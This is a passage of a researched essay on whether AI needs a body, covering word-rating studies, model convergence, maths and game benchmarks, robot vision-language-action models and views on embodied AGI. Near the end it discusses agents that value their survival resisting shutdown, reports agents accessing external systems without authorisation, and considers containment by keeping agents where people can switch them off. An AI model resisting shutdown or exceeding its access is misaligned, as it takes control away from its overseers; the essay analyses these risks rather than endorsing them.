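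Even a good internal map doesn't link its points to real places. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested how much it takes to add such links. They typed out small grids for GPT-3, gave it examples of what "left" meant in them, and asked about related words such as "right". They did the same with colour names and numerical colour codes. GPT-3 often handled words it had no examples for, while smaller models struggled. This suggests that if a model already has the right relations among its words, a few examples may be enough to link a whole group of them to something else. Patel and Pavlick linked the words only to typed grids and codes, which are still symbols. Linking them to real things would require a sensor such as a camera, which need not be part of a body.

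### How models and people rate words

Probes can show that a model has learned some of what people know about a subject. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts that models miss. They took about 4,400 English words that large groups of people had already rated and gave four language models the same instructions as the raters. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images.

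Eleven of the 18 rating scales concerned the body. Six measured how much people experience a thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it by acting with a particular body part, such as the hand or foot. These ratings came from the Lancaster norms, which, according to *Words that make SENSE* (2026), cover 39,707 words and draw on 3,500 people. The other seven scales covered qualities such as how good, exciting or big something is.

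Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people less well than the people agreed with one another on each scale. In 16 of the 28 comparisons on the seven scales that did not concern the body, they found no evidence that the model did worse. The same was true of 4 of the 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of the 20 for actions, and all six of these involved GPT-4.

The comparison favors the models. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), a study of metaphor ratings, points out that a language model approximates an average person. An average usually agrees with individuals better than they agree with one another, because their quirks cancel out. This may be why GPT-4's ratings for touch and for actions of the hand and arm agreed with people's slightly better than other people's ratings did, although GPT-4 has never touched anything. It also makes the many failures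 on the bodily scales stronger evidence of a weakness. In the metaphor study, models similarly judged the familiarity of mental metaphors well but did only moderately well with physical ones, and their ratings were further from people's for metaphors that are easy to picture.

Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4 tended to improve more over GPT-3.5 on scales that people's ratings linked more closely to sight, such as how easy a thing is to imagine. The strength of that link accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between scales, but only 26% for the change from PaLM to Gemini. The later models may also have been larger or trained on better text, so images may not explain all of the improvement.

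Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the particularly poor match on actions. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. An experiment by Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, makes the first more plausible. They trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, further on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others, comparing which words the model and people treated as similar across the senses and actions. The correlation with the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match.

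The model improved without acquiring a body. Ratings of Dutch words also raised its score on English words, to 0.58. Even when the Dutch ratings covered only the senses, the match for actions rose from 0.11 to 0.35. Perhaps the model already contained much of this information but had not used it to produce ratings.

However, what the model learned may have been narrow. When Wu and colleagues trained it on a question-and-answer task instead, its ratings hardly improved, whereas a person who learned what shouting feels like could use that knowledge in more than one format. Before the additional training, the model had done worst on sight, with a correlation of −0.08, even though GPT-4o-mini can process images. Learning from pictures evidently doesn't guarantee human-like judgements about what people see.

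All these ratings measure agreement with typical people, which is different from understanding. A woman born without arms might say that she doesn't experience juggling with her hands. Her rating would be correct even though it differed from the average, and she could still understand juggling perfectly well.

### Whether models of text and images converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Phillip Isola and two colleagues proposed that models trained on text and models trained on photographs might come to organise the world in similar ways, since both kinds of data reflect the same world. They gave about a thousand pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, did the same for its caption in the language model, and counted how many of the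 ten matched. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to agree more with the vision models.

The highest score was only 0.16, where 1 means complete agreement. Chance would give about 0.01, so the similarity was real, but on average fewer than two in ten neighbours were the same. Huh and colleagues left open whether the match was poor or was strong but partly hidden by noise. The test was also fairly easy, because in a set of a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbours of a dog picture may just be the other dog pictures. Two models can match on that even if they represent dogs differently in every other way.

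In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić criticised earlier measurements of convergence between models. Larger networks tend to get higher similarity scores whatever they have learned, so an increase in size can look like convergence. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still placed the same things close together. For example, a text model and an image model might both place spoons near forks but differ in how far they place them from bicycles.

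Even complete convergence between language models and vision models would be limited evidence about whether intelligence needs a body. The vision models had no bodies either, and they learned from photographs that people had chosen to take, usually from about eye level. The evidence would be stronger if systems that learned from text came to resemble systems that had learned by acting for themselves.

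### Mathematics, unfamiliar games and rooms

Turing's 1948 list of work suited to a machine without a body included mathematics, and bodiless systems are now extremely good at it. When FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch later corrected the set, leaving 43 problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology site, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the new version. Astra then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI system, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

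On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI acknowledged that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez argued in 2000 that people built mathematics out of bodily metaphors, such as collecting objects and moving along a path. That may be how people invented it, but some language models can evidently do mathematics that most people can't, even though they have no body.

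A model might succeed at mathematics because it has been trained on so much mathematical writing. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is harder to prepare for in that way. It consists of small games on a coloured grid, with no instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game, and the score depends partly on how many actions the player takes. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the best AI score at the test's release in March as 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

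*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports the foundation's September tests of Astra with two set-ups. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing a model's context, the record of events it can draw on. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models. The difference between the two figures is more relevant to the question of bodies, because Astra had no body in either case. Most of what looked like a large gap in its ability to explore came from how the surrounding software handled its record of the game.

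A defender of embodiment could reply that the pieces Astra moved around the grid were simple virtual bodies, which is a fair description of some of the games. But a system that can adopt such a body for a few minutes and then give it up doesn't seem to have needed one to become intelligent, unless it practised on many similar games in training, which outsiders can't check. Mitchell's warning about tests also applies. People tend to name a test after a broad ability when a system could pass it with a much narrower one.

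Models have been weaker at judging real space. *Thinking in Space* (2024), by Jihan Yang and colleagues, tested them on videos filmed by someone moving through rooms. The models had to say, for example, how far apart two pieces of furniture were, or which way to turn to reach one of them. People averaged 79%, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 45%. When the researchers asked it to mark the objects on a grid, it placed neighbouring objects fairly well but often got the overall layout of the room wrong.

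That model is long out of date. In *Cambrian-S* (2025), several of the same researchers trained a model on a large collection of spatial questions and raised its score on the test by about 30 percentage points, again without giving it a body. People can usually keep count of objects as they walk round a house, but the model still did badly when it had to count objects across many rooms, or remember where unusual ones had appeared, in videos lasting up to several hours.

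Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, think that models trained on text and images have difficulty in real physical and social settings because they lack a living organism's experience, including its actions and its sense of internal states such as hunger. They propose modeling both in software. The improvement in *Cambrian-S* suggests that part of the problem was a shortage of suitable training data. The remaining errors could have several causes, including poor memory for long videos, so they don't show that lacking a body is the cause.

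### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. They define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. These come from five published definitions, including Legg and Hutter's. They conclude that if a system without a body can have each property, intelligence doesn't require a body.

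Motivation is the property that seems most closely tied to living bodies, since animals have to keep themselves alive. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a long and difficult goal in a changing environment, and that a sufficiently complex digital goal could demand as much intelligence. An algorithm that cares about nothing could be intelligent if it achieved the goals people gave it. This seems right if intelligence means success at goals. They also say that motivation requires grounding, because a system that only predicts symbols has no reason to prefer one to another unless something outside the symbols makes some states better. This is less convincing, because a program that learns chess by playing against itself prefers winning positions, and the rules of chess define winning without referring to anything beyond the board. Either motivation doesn't always need grounding, or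 any reward counts as grounding and the requirement is very weak.

They accept that prediction needs neither a body nor grounding, and their evidence is the success of language models at predicting text.

Ma and Narayanan argue that an understanding of causes comes from acting and observing what changes, which can happen in a digital environment. A program that edits a file and finds that another program no longer works has learned something about causes. This example supports their claim that a body is unnecessary, but their further claim that interaction is necessary is doubtful. People learn from others that smoking causes cancer without running the experiment, and Ma and Narayanan mention systems that learned about gravity from video alone. They could answer that predicting how an object falls is different from understanding why it falls, but they would then need a test that separates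 the two.

Learning from experience requires a way to tell good states from bad and a way to reach better ones. Reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to obtain more reward, provides both. Programs without bodies have used it to surpass people at chess and Go. Language models in use can learn from experience only in a weaker form, because companies normally keep their learned parameters fixed. The models have to rely on notes or on the record of the current task instead.

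Even if all four cases succeed, it could be that different bodiless systems can each have one of the properties but no single system can have all four. The games in ARC-AGI-3 help to close this gap, because a player has to work out a goal, predict the effects of its actions, find out what causes what and learn from its mistakes. Astra seems to have had all four properties at once, each to a modest degree.

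Ma and Narayanan's own illustration is less helpful. They imagine an online agent that has to earn a certain amount of money by selling code and simple programs. A cooperative human transfers money and passes identity checks for it. The human adds no intelligence, because all the ideas must come from the agent, but the example would be cleaner if the agent didn't have the use of someone's hands.

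They also discuss the objection that experience contains more than symbols can convey, and point out that digital samples can reproduce a continuous signal exactly if taken often enough relative to the signal's highest frequency. A file could therefore contain everything in a recording of a violin, but this doesn't show that anyone has recorded what the violinist's fingers feel.

Like Legg and Hutter's definition, the list of properties leaves out the body from the start, so it won't persuade defenders of the constitutive claim. Ma and Narayanan also concede a good deal to the practical claim. They think a body might be the only feasible way to acquire physical intuition, though they don't consider such intuition necessary for intelligence. They also expect artificial intelligence to arise first in systems with bodies. That expectation already looks too generous to the practical claim, since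 the strongest candidates so far by their own four tests have no bodies.

### Borrowed experience

Defenders of embodiment also reply that language models rely on the experience of the people who wrote their training text. Millions of writers have burned their fingers, carried shopping and parked cars, and a model that answers questions about these things draws on what they learned. On this view, the model's success shows how much people can learn through their bodies.

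A language model could hardly have learned about parking without text written by people, who have bodies. But the developmental claim, as usually stated, is that a system needs a body of its own to become intelligent. If a model can become intelligent by using people's experience, this claim is false. It could still be true that somebody has to have a body at some point, but this weaker claim would allow any number of bodiless minds to learn from embodied ones.

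People also learn most of what they know from others. Pothos and Widdows, who count the lack of a body among the current limitations of chatbots, attribute much of human achievement to communities of knowledge that depend on written language. A geologist can understand the Earth's core without having been there. A defender of embodiment can answer that she understands it by comparing it with things she has touched, such as hot metal, while a language model has no physical experience to start from. This is Harnad's point about learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary. But the Othello network had no physical experience either, and it learned to represent the board from lists of moves.

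The Othello network also didn't borrow anyone's bodily experience. People wrote the rules of Othello, but a computer generated the 20 million training games by choosing legal moves at random. Programs that learn chess or Go entirely by playing against themselves don't rely on human games either. These are clear examples of learning without a body or borrowed experience, but they are all narrow. No system has yet acquired anything like the general abilities of a language model without human text, so nobody knows whether one could.

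The reply also implies that models will lack whatever people don't write down. The poor match on actions in Xu and colleagues' study fits this, because people rarely describe their movements in detail. But if the experience is missing only because nobody recorded it, video, measurements of muscle activity or more questionnaires could supply some of it, as the human ratings did for GPT-4o-mini.

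## 2022 to 2026: whether to give artificial agents bodies

Engineers can also collect some of the information that people never write down by connecting a model to a robot. Robots are expensive, so whether to use one depends on what the agent is for. An agent that does accounts needs only files and a network connection, while one that clears tables needs arms. It is harder to say whether learning to clear tables makes an agent better at anything else.

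### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

Many new robots run on a vision-language-action model, a term that Google researchers introduced in 2023 with a system called RT-2. Engineers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web, and train it on recordings of robots until it can produce movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write such a model as

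π(A_t | o_t), with o_t = [I_t, ℓ_t, q_t] and A_t = [a_t, a_(t+1), …, a_(t+H−1)].

The observation o_t consists of the camera images I_t, the instruction ℓ_t, and the state q_t of the robot's body, such as its joint angles. Given an observation, the model π assigns probabilities to possible "chunks" A_t, each a sequence of the next H actions. Suppose the instruction is "put the cup in the sink". The model converts patches of the images, the words, and the joint angles into lists of numbers, and its layers combine them, so the cup's position in the images affects which way the arm moves. The model then outputs perhaps half a second of movement. The robot carries this out, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats until the cup is in the sink.

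RT-2 produced its movements as text. Its designers divided the range of each movement, such as shifting the gripper sideways, into 256 numbered steps, and the model output a step number for each movement. This method needs no change to the language model, but it is slow, and the largest version of RT-2 produced only one to three actions per second. Many newer systems add an "action expert", a smaller network that starts from random numbers and corrects them over several rounds until they describe a smooth motion. The usual technique, flow matching, works well when there are several good ways to move. If half the people who demonstrated a task passed a vase on the left and half on the right, a model that learned their average would knock it over, whereas one trained with flow matching can learn to pass on one side or the other.

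Working with a body also imposes deadlines. If a robot pauses to compute while pouring tea, the cup will overflow. π0, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk of motor commands, but it can send up to 50 commands a second because each chunk contains many. Some robots compute the next chunk while the current one is still running and adjust it so that the two join smoothly. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) similarly say that a Google model that plans for robots must reason about space quickly as well as accurately.

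The model that controls a robot can run outside it. RT-2, for example, ran in the cloud. One model can also often control several kinds of robot. These systems are close to the "post-embodied" minds that Goertzel proposed, because they have one or more bodies but did much of their learning without them.

### What robots gain from the web

In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 handled unfamiliar situations roughly twice as well as Google's previous model, RT-1, and other systems, according to HeadTopics' *ロボット基盤モデルの現状と課題*, a Japanese article on the state of robot models. Web training probably explains much of the improvement, but some may have come from size, since RT-1 had 35 million parameters and RT-2 had up to 55 billion. PaLM-E, another Google model of 2023, was larger still, with 562 billion parameters. It planned tasks for robots instead of controlling their movements, and it learned better from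 a mixture of tasks than from each task alone.

Physical Intelligence ran a more informative test on π0.5, a 2025 model that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. The engineers trained versions of the model with parts of the data left out. Kadam and Parsa report that data from other robots and other places helped considerably in unfamiliar homes. Web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. Every version started from a model already trained on web data, so the test measured only the benefit of continuing to use web data during robot training.

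Reasoning in words can help too. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to write out a plan and locate the relevant objects before moving the robot. Its success rate rose by 28 percentage points without more robot data.

The best systems of 2026 combine many sources, which makes it hard to tell what each one contributes. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that joins a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model to an action expert with 860 million parameters. A separate image generator, trained on web pictures and videos, draws what the scene should look like a moment later. This picture can show details missing from an instruction to open the fridge, such as how the gripper should hold the handle. The engineers also labelled each recording with its speed, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, so the model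 could learn from clumsy attempts without imitating them.

π0.7 folded a T-shirt on a robot for which the training data contained no laundry. Ai and colleagues report that it did so as well as expert human operators who were controlling that robot remotely for the first time. A person could also talk it through a new task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. These are the company's own tests. If they hold up, a skill learned with one body can transfer to a rather different one, so at least some of what a robot learns does not depend on the details of its limbs.

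Models can also learn from films of people at work. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that such films helped only after a model had trained on a sufficiently varied set of robots, scenes and tasks. The films could then nearly double the model's performance in situations that only they covered.

Published scores can make robots seem more capable than they are. *Embodied-R1.5* (2026) reports that a model without large-scale prior training on actions scored 97.3% on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, slightly above the 97.1% of the best model with such training. But Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced that Google's latest system could control a whole humanoid and that a smaller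 version could adapt to a new two-armed robot from typically fewer than 200 examples, but it gave no success rates. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, written after a visit to the main robot-learning conference in Austin that autumn, concluded that general-purpose robots were still a long way off.

### Whether robot training improves reasoning

If the practical claim is true of intelligence in general, training a model to control a robot should make it better at problems unrelated to robots, or at least make those problems easier to learn. Early results showed the opposite. Google reported that the smallest version of PaLM-E, with 12 billion parameters, lost about 87% of its language-generation performance after it was trained on images and robot tasks, while the largest version lost about 4%. A bigger model evidently has room for the new skills, but even the largest one didn't get better at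 generating language.

Engineers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting, and they now work to prevent it. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a model whose training data included 3.4% ordinary images, questions and text, partly to preserve its general knowledge. *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training* (2025) uses a similar mixture so that the model doesn't lose its ability to reason. Physical Intelligence keeps the corrections that train the action expert from reaching the rest of the network. These precautions suggest that learning to move doesn't reliably make a model better at thinking.

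The most favourable result comes from *Embodied-R1.5*, which compared a model before and after training on embodied tasks. The model's scores on seven general vision benchmarks barely fell overall, and they rose on two, MMMU (college-level questions with pictures) and ScienceQA (school science questions). This only weakly supports the practical claim, because the training taught the model to reason about robots and physical scenes, and the engineers added the part that controls motors afterwards. The paper also didn't compare the model with one given the same amount of training on ordinary questions, which might have improved more.

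Reasoning about bodies and controlling one may be fairly separate skills. *Vlaser* (2025) found that training that greatly improved a model's scores on embodied-reasoning tests did not necessarily make it better at controlling a robot. The training method also matters. In *Robot-R1* (2025), models trained with rewards improved across a range of embodied reasoning tasks, while models trained to reproduce correct answers often got worse at some of them. All of those tasks concerned robots, so the result is little evidence about other kinds of reasoning.

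A simpler experiment tested interaction without a robot. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed an 8-billion-parameter model pictures of small towers of coloured blocks with one block out of place. In the interactive version, the model made 16 attempts at each picture, each time typing how far to move the block and receiving a reward based on where the block ended up and whether the tower stood. In the other version, it learned from correct answers. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues expected trial and error to teach the model more general lessons about physics, as it seems to do for children.

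When asked whether a tower was stable, the model that learned from rewards was right 94.3% of the time and the model that learned from answers was right 96.9% of the time. Neither kind of training transferred reliably to related tasks. Among models that had practised centring the top block, those that learned from rewards were somewhat better at judging stability, scoring 0.79 against 0.62. But when models that had learned to move a block sideways and upwards had to move it only sideways, the one that learned from answers scored 19.3 out of 20 and the one that learned from rewards scored 5.4, partly because it kept giving two numbers when the task called for one.

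The result counts against the idea that any interaction will produce an intuitive grasp of physics. It is a poor test of whether bodies help, because the model had no body, made only one move per picture and never watched a tower fall. A fair test of the practical claim would take two copies of the same model, give one a body and the other an equal amount of other training, and then test both on problems in law, medicine or mathematics. Nobody has yet run that experiment on a large scale. The evidence so far suggests that robot training can leave general reasoning intact, but not that it makes reasoning easier to acquire.

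### What each kind of interface costs

Engineers can give an agent experience through a robot, a virtual body, a learned world model or purely digital actions such as running programs. A world model predicts what will happen next, often after a proposed action, which lets the agent try out an action before taking it. It is not an interface, because consulting it changes nothing outside the agent. Kadam and Parsa collected most of the training figures in this table.

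| Source of experience | Examples of the data | Main costs | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical body | About 10,000 hours for π0; about 20,000 for a 2026 model, LingBot-VLA | Robots, operators, repairs and waiting | Household cleaning and laundry, with limited reliability |
| Virtual body | 780,000 simulated runs for NVIDIA's GR00T N1; 7.2 million for Qwen-VLA | Building the simulator and correcting its errors | Walking skills that transfer to real legs |
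| Learned world model | 38 million web video clips for GR-2, a video generator later trained on robots | Computing, and plans that rest on wrong predictions | Pictures of subgoals; some handling of new objects |
| Digital action | Trillions of tokens of text, then practice with programs | Computing, and tasks with answers a program can check | Research mathematics and software |

A major advantage of a virtual body is that it can fall over without damage. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single graphics processor. The robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and the controller then worked on a physical robot. The method suits walking because engineers can calculate fairly accurately how a stiff leg meets the ground. Dough, wet cloth and tangled cables are harder to simulate, and an agent trained on an inaccurate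 simulation will learn to handle the simulated material rather than the real one.

World models need much less robot data because they learn mainly from video. In 2025, researchers at Meta trained one called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, and then on fewer than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. To choose an action, the system predicts the results of many candidates and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. It could pick up and move objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. This suggests that, at least for simple jobs, a robot can learn most of what it needs to know about objects by watching rather than through a body.

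Data from physical work is getting cheaper to collect. ChinaTalk reports that Maniformer, a Chinese company founded in February 2026, had collected more than a million hours of it. The company pays people about 12 dollars per usable hour to do housework with hand-held grippers. At that rate, a million hours would cost about 12 million dollars in wages, which is not much for a large AI company. Robots remain expensive, and one top-of-the-line mechanical hand cost 50,000 dollars. A text interface costs almost nothing by comparison, so for any job an agent can do on a computer, a body would have to improve its thinking a great deal to be worth the price.

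### Why some researchers still want bodies

In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, an essay for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue for giving artificial agents bodies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a machine that can learn and reason as well as people across a wide range of tasks. They argue that a plan has to fit the body that will carry it out. A robot can't follow a route to the other side of a building if it is too tall for the doorway or too heavy for the floor. They also argue that a sentence is only an interpretation of a scene. If someone says that a banana is ripe enough to eat, the explanation of why ultimately depends on other people having eaten bananas of that colour without getting ill.

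The doorway example shows that a planner needs information about a body. An architect has this kind of information when she designs a corridor for wheelchairs, even if she has never used one. In the banana example, somebody must have eaten a banana, but the system giving the advice can rely on that person's experience.

Tan and Jaiswal's main argument is that, with no agreed test for AGI, recognition will depend on what convinces people. They think most careful researchers would remain unconvinced until a robot had coped with the real world for a long time. They may be right about what would persuade researchers, but a system might have general intelligence without ever giving such a demonstration. The essay's examples of failure, such as invented facts and poor common sense, were typical of the language models of early 2023.

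*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, goes further and hypothesises that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Its definition of embodiment includes simulated systems that sense and act, have physical constraints and keep the same identity over time. Its main evidence is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, but these agents are a small and biased sample produced by evolution. The report also accepts that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and says a body may be the key to the "actual" kind. Without a test that separates the two kinds, the distinction between them is only verbal.

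The report's argument about learning is stronger. Unlike a language model with fixed parameters, an animal keeps learning from the results of its actions. An agent affected by the results of its own actions is constantly corrected by them, which is a good reason to let agents keep learning while they are in use. But an agent can get such corrections without a body, as a program that repairs software does when it finds out whether its repairs worked.

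The computer scientist Yann LeCun's position differs from that of the supporters of embodiment, though he is often counted among them. Tan and Jaiswal noticed that his 2022 and 2023 work on world models hardly mentions bodies. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds such models, and the French site Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks they lack sensory data. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as all the text that trains a large language model. But people born blind become intelligent without this visual data, and if language models lack video, a system can be given it without a body.

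### Whether experience is enough

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, offered an alternative in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI systems are running out of useful human data to imitate, and imitation alone will not take them much beyond what people already know. They propose that future agents learn mostly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world instead of a person's opinion of an answer. An agent that helps someone get fit might learn from the person's heart rate and sleep, and one that teaches Spanish might learn from exam results.

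Their best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more using a proof checker, a program that verifies each step. AlphaProof had nothing resembling a body, but its environment provided fast, error-free feedback and let it retry without limit.

Silver and Sutton allow for robots, and mention agents that could operate a telescope or a laboratory arm, but they treat a body as one source of experience among many. This view seems more plausible, since a good digital environment can also provide everything that *NeuroAI and Beyond* describes a body contributing to learning. Its weakness is that few subjects have a test of success as reliable as a proof checker. Heart rate, for example, is a poor measure of health, and an agent that learned only to change it might give bad advice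 about how much coffee to drink. Physical work provides some unambiguous feedback, such as when a robot drops a plate. The block-tower experiment also suggests that learning from one's own attempts does not guarantee general lessons.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a computer scientist who works on developmental robotics, thinks the question is too general. In the interview *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), he responds to the question of whether a chatbot could be intelligent by saying that intelligence is always suited to a family of problems. A body is central for creatures whose problems are physical, but it may matter much less where physics is less relevant. He adds that a system without a human body will have great difficulty understanding language as humans do. Even if he is right, a user who wants a contract checked may not care whether the system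 understands it as a human would.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly reaches a similar conclusion in The Technium's *The Need For a Body*. He expects machines that work closely with people to have bodies, possibly spread over many devices, and others to manage without. He also describes a view he does not share, that a body is scaffolding. On this view, a machine would need a body to learn about cause and effect, but engineers could then move what it had learned into systems without one. This is the developmental claim, and its practical consequences are different for software than for animals. Every child has to learn to walk, but if one robot learned something essential, a company could quickly copy it into many chatbots. So even if the developmental claim were true, most artificial agents would not need bodies of their own.

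### Machines with something to lose

None of these proposals gives a machine its own reason to care what happens. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio addressed that problem in a 2019 paper, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, they asked, whose goals are they? An animal's goals come from homeostasis, the regulation of temperature, blood sugar and other conditions that keep it alive. Damasio has long argued that feelings are how an animal experiences the state of its own body, and that they guide its choices.

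Man and Damasio proposed building robots that can be hurt. These robots would have soft bodies full of sensors that register pressure, heat and tears, whereas engineers usually make robots tougher. Each robot's overall goal would be to keep itself in working order. It would learn to connect what it sees and hears with what happens to its body, associating a thorn bush with torn skin, for example, and a charging station with relief. Man and Damasio hoped this would help robots adapt to unfamiliar places, give them an equivalent of feeling and provide a way to study consciousness.

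One clear attraction of the proposal is that a body gives a robot a rough way to evaluate new situations. A designer can't write a separate reward for everything the robot may meet, but almost anything can help or harm its body. It is less clear that the body has to be soft or physical. A program could have to earn its computing time and shut down permanently when it ran out. A defender could answer that a body can be damaged in many ways and to many degrees, while an account balance is a single number. But that is a reason to give the program more things to maintain, which is also possible in software.

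In a personal statement in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Jean-Marc Fellous suggests giving AI systems artificial emotions modelled on how chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin adjust brain activity. He thinks these emotions could help a system decide what is worth learning and make it seek knowledge without a prompt. He notes that emotions often involve the body, but the mechanism he describes adjusts a network from within, so engineers could presumably build it into a system without a body.

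A more serious objection is that an agent which values its own survival has a reason to resist anyone who wants to switch it off. An agent that doesn't value its survival might also resist, because it can't finish its task once it is off, but designers can try to train that tendency away. In Man and Damasio's robot, self-preservation is the purpose of the design. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist who also contributed a statement to the report, expects that human-like agents would pursue goals of their own, and describes this as both their promise and their danger. He thinks systems that answer questions and operate software can be enormously useful without goals of their own.

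Building vulnerable machines also raises a moral problem, because if such a machine had something like feelings, its makers would have deliberately built something that can suffer. Without feelings, it would be a robot with good damage sensors. Man and Damasio reported no experiment, so there is no measured advantage yet to weigh against either risk.

### Whether a body limits an agent's power

Man and Damasio wanted to give machines bodies so that they would have motives. *Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI*, a LessWrong essay, proposes that a body would also limit a machine's power. To move a cup, a person has to send signals along nerves, contract muscles and overcome the cup's inertia. The essay suggests that these delays and limits are a natural safety mechanism, which engineers are removing as they build systems that exist as information spread across networks. It recommends deliberately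 using embodiment to constrain future AI.

This is partly right. An arm can move only one or two cups at a time, and a robot that leaves the building has to go through a door, where somebody may notice it. Software can run much faster than a muscle can contract, and it can be in many places at once.

But the limit comes from the arm, and it no longer applies once the agent has another way to act. A general has an ordinary body and can start a war by telephone. A robot with a network connection can send messages as fast as a chatbot can, and if its controller runs on a cloud service, an operator can use copies of that controller in a thousand other robots. A chess program on a disconnected computer has no body and almost no power over anything. An agent's power depends on which channels it has, how fast it can use them, how many copies are running and what permissions they have.

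Lacking a body does not keep an agent harmless either. In 2026, agents without bodies from OpenAI and Anthropic accessed external computer systems without authorisation. An agent without a body can also pay or persuade people to do physical tasks for it, like those the human helper does in Ma and Narayanan's example.

Giving such an agent a body would let it do more, including more harm. A humanoid robot's mistake can break someone's wrist as well as mislead them as a chatbot's can, so robots need extra precautions. Parada reports that Google's robot planner can detect a person nearby and stop the robot if they come too close, and that a new test measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions and asks for help when uncertain.

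The safety advantage the essay seeks comes from keeping an agent in one place, where people can find it and turn it off. Engineers could get this from a robot that carries its own computer and has no network connection, or from a computer in a locked room. The computer would be cheaper and couldn't move on its own.
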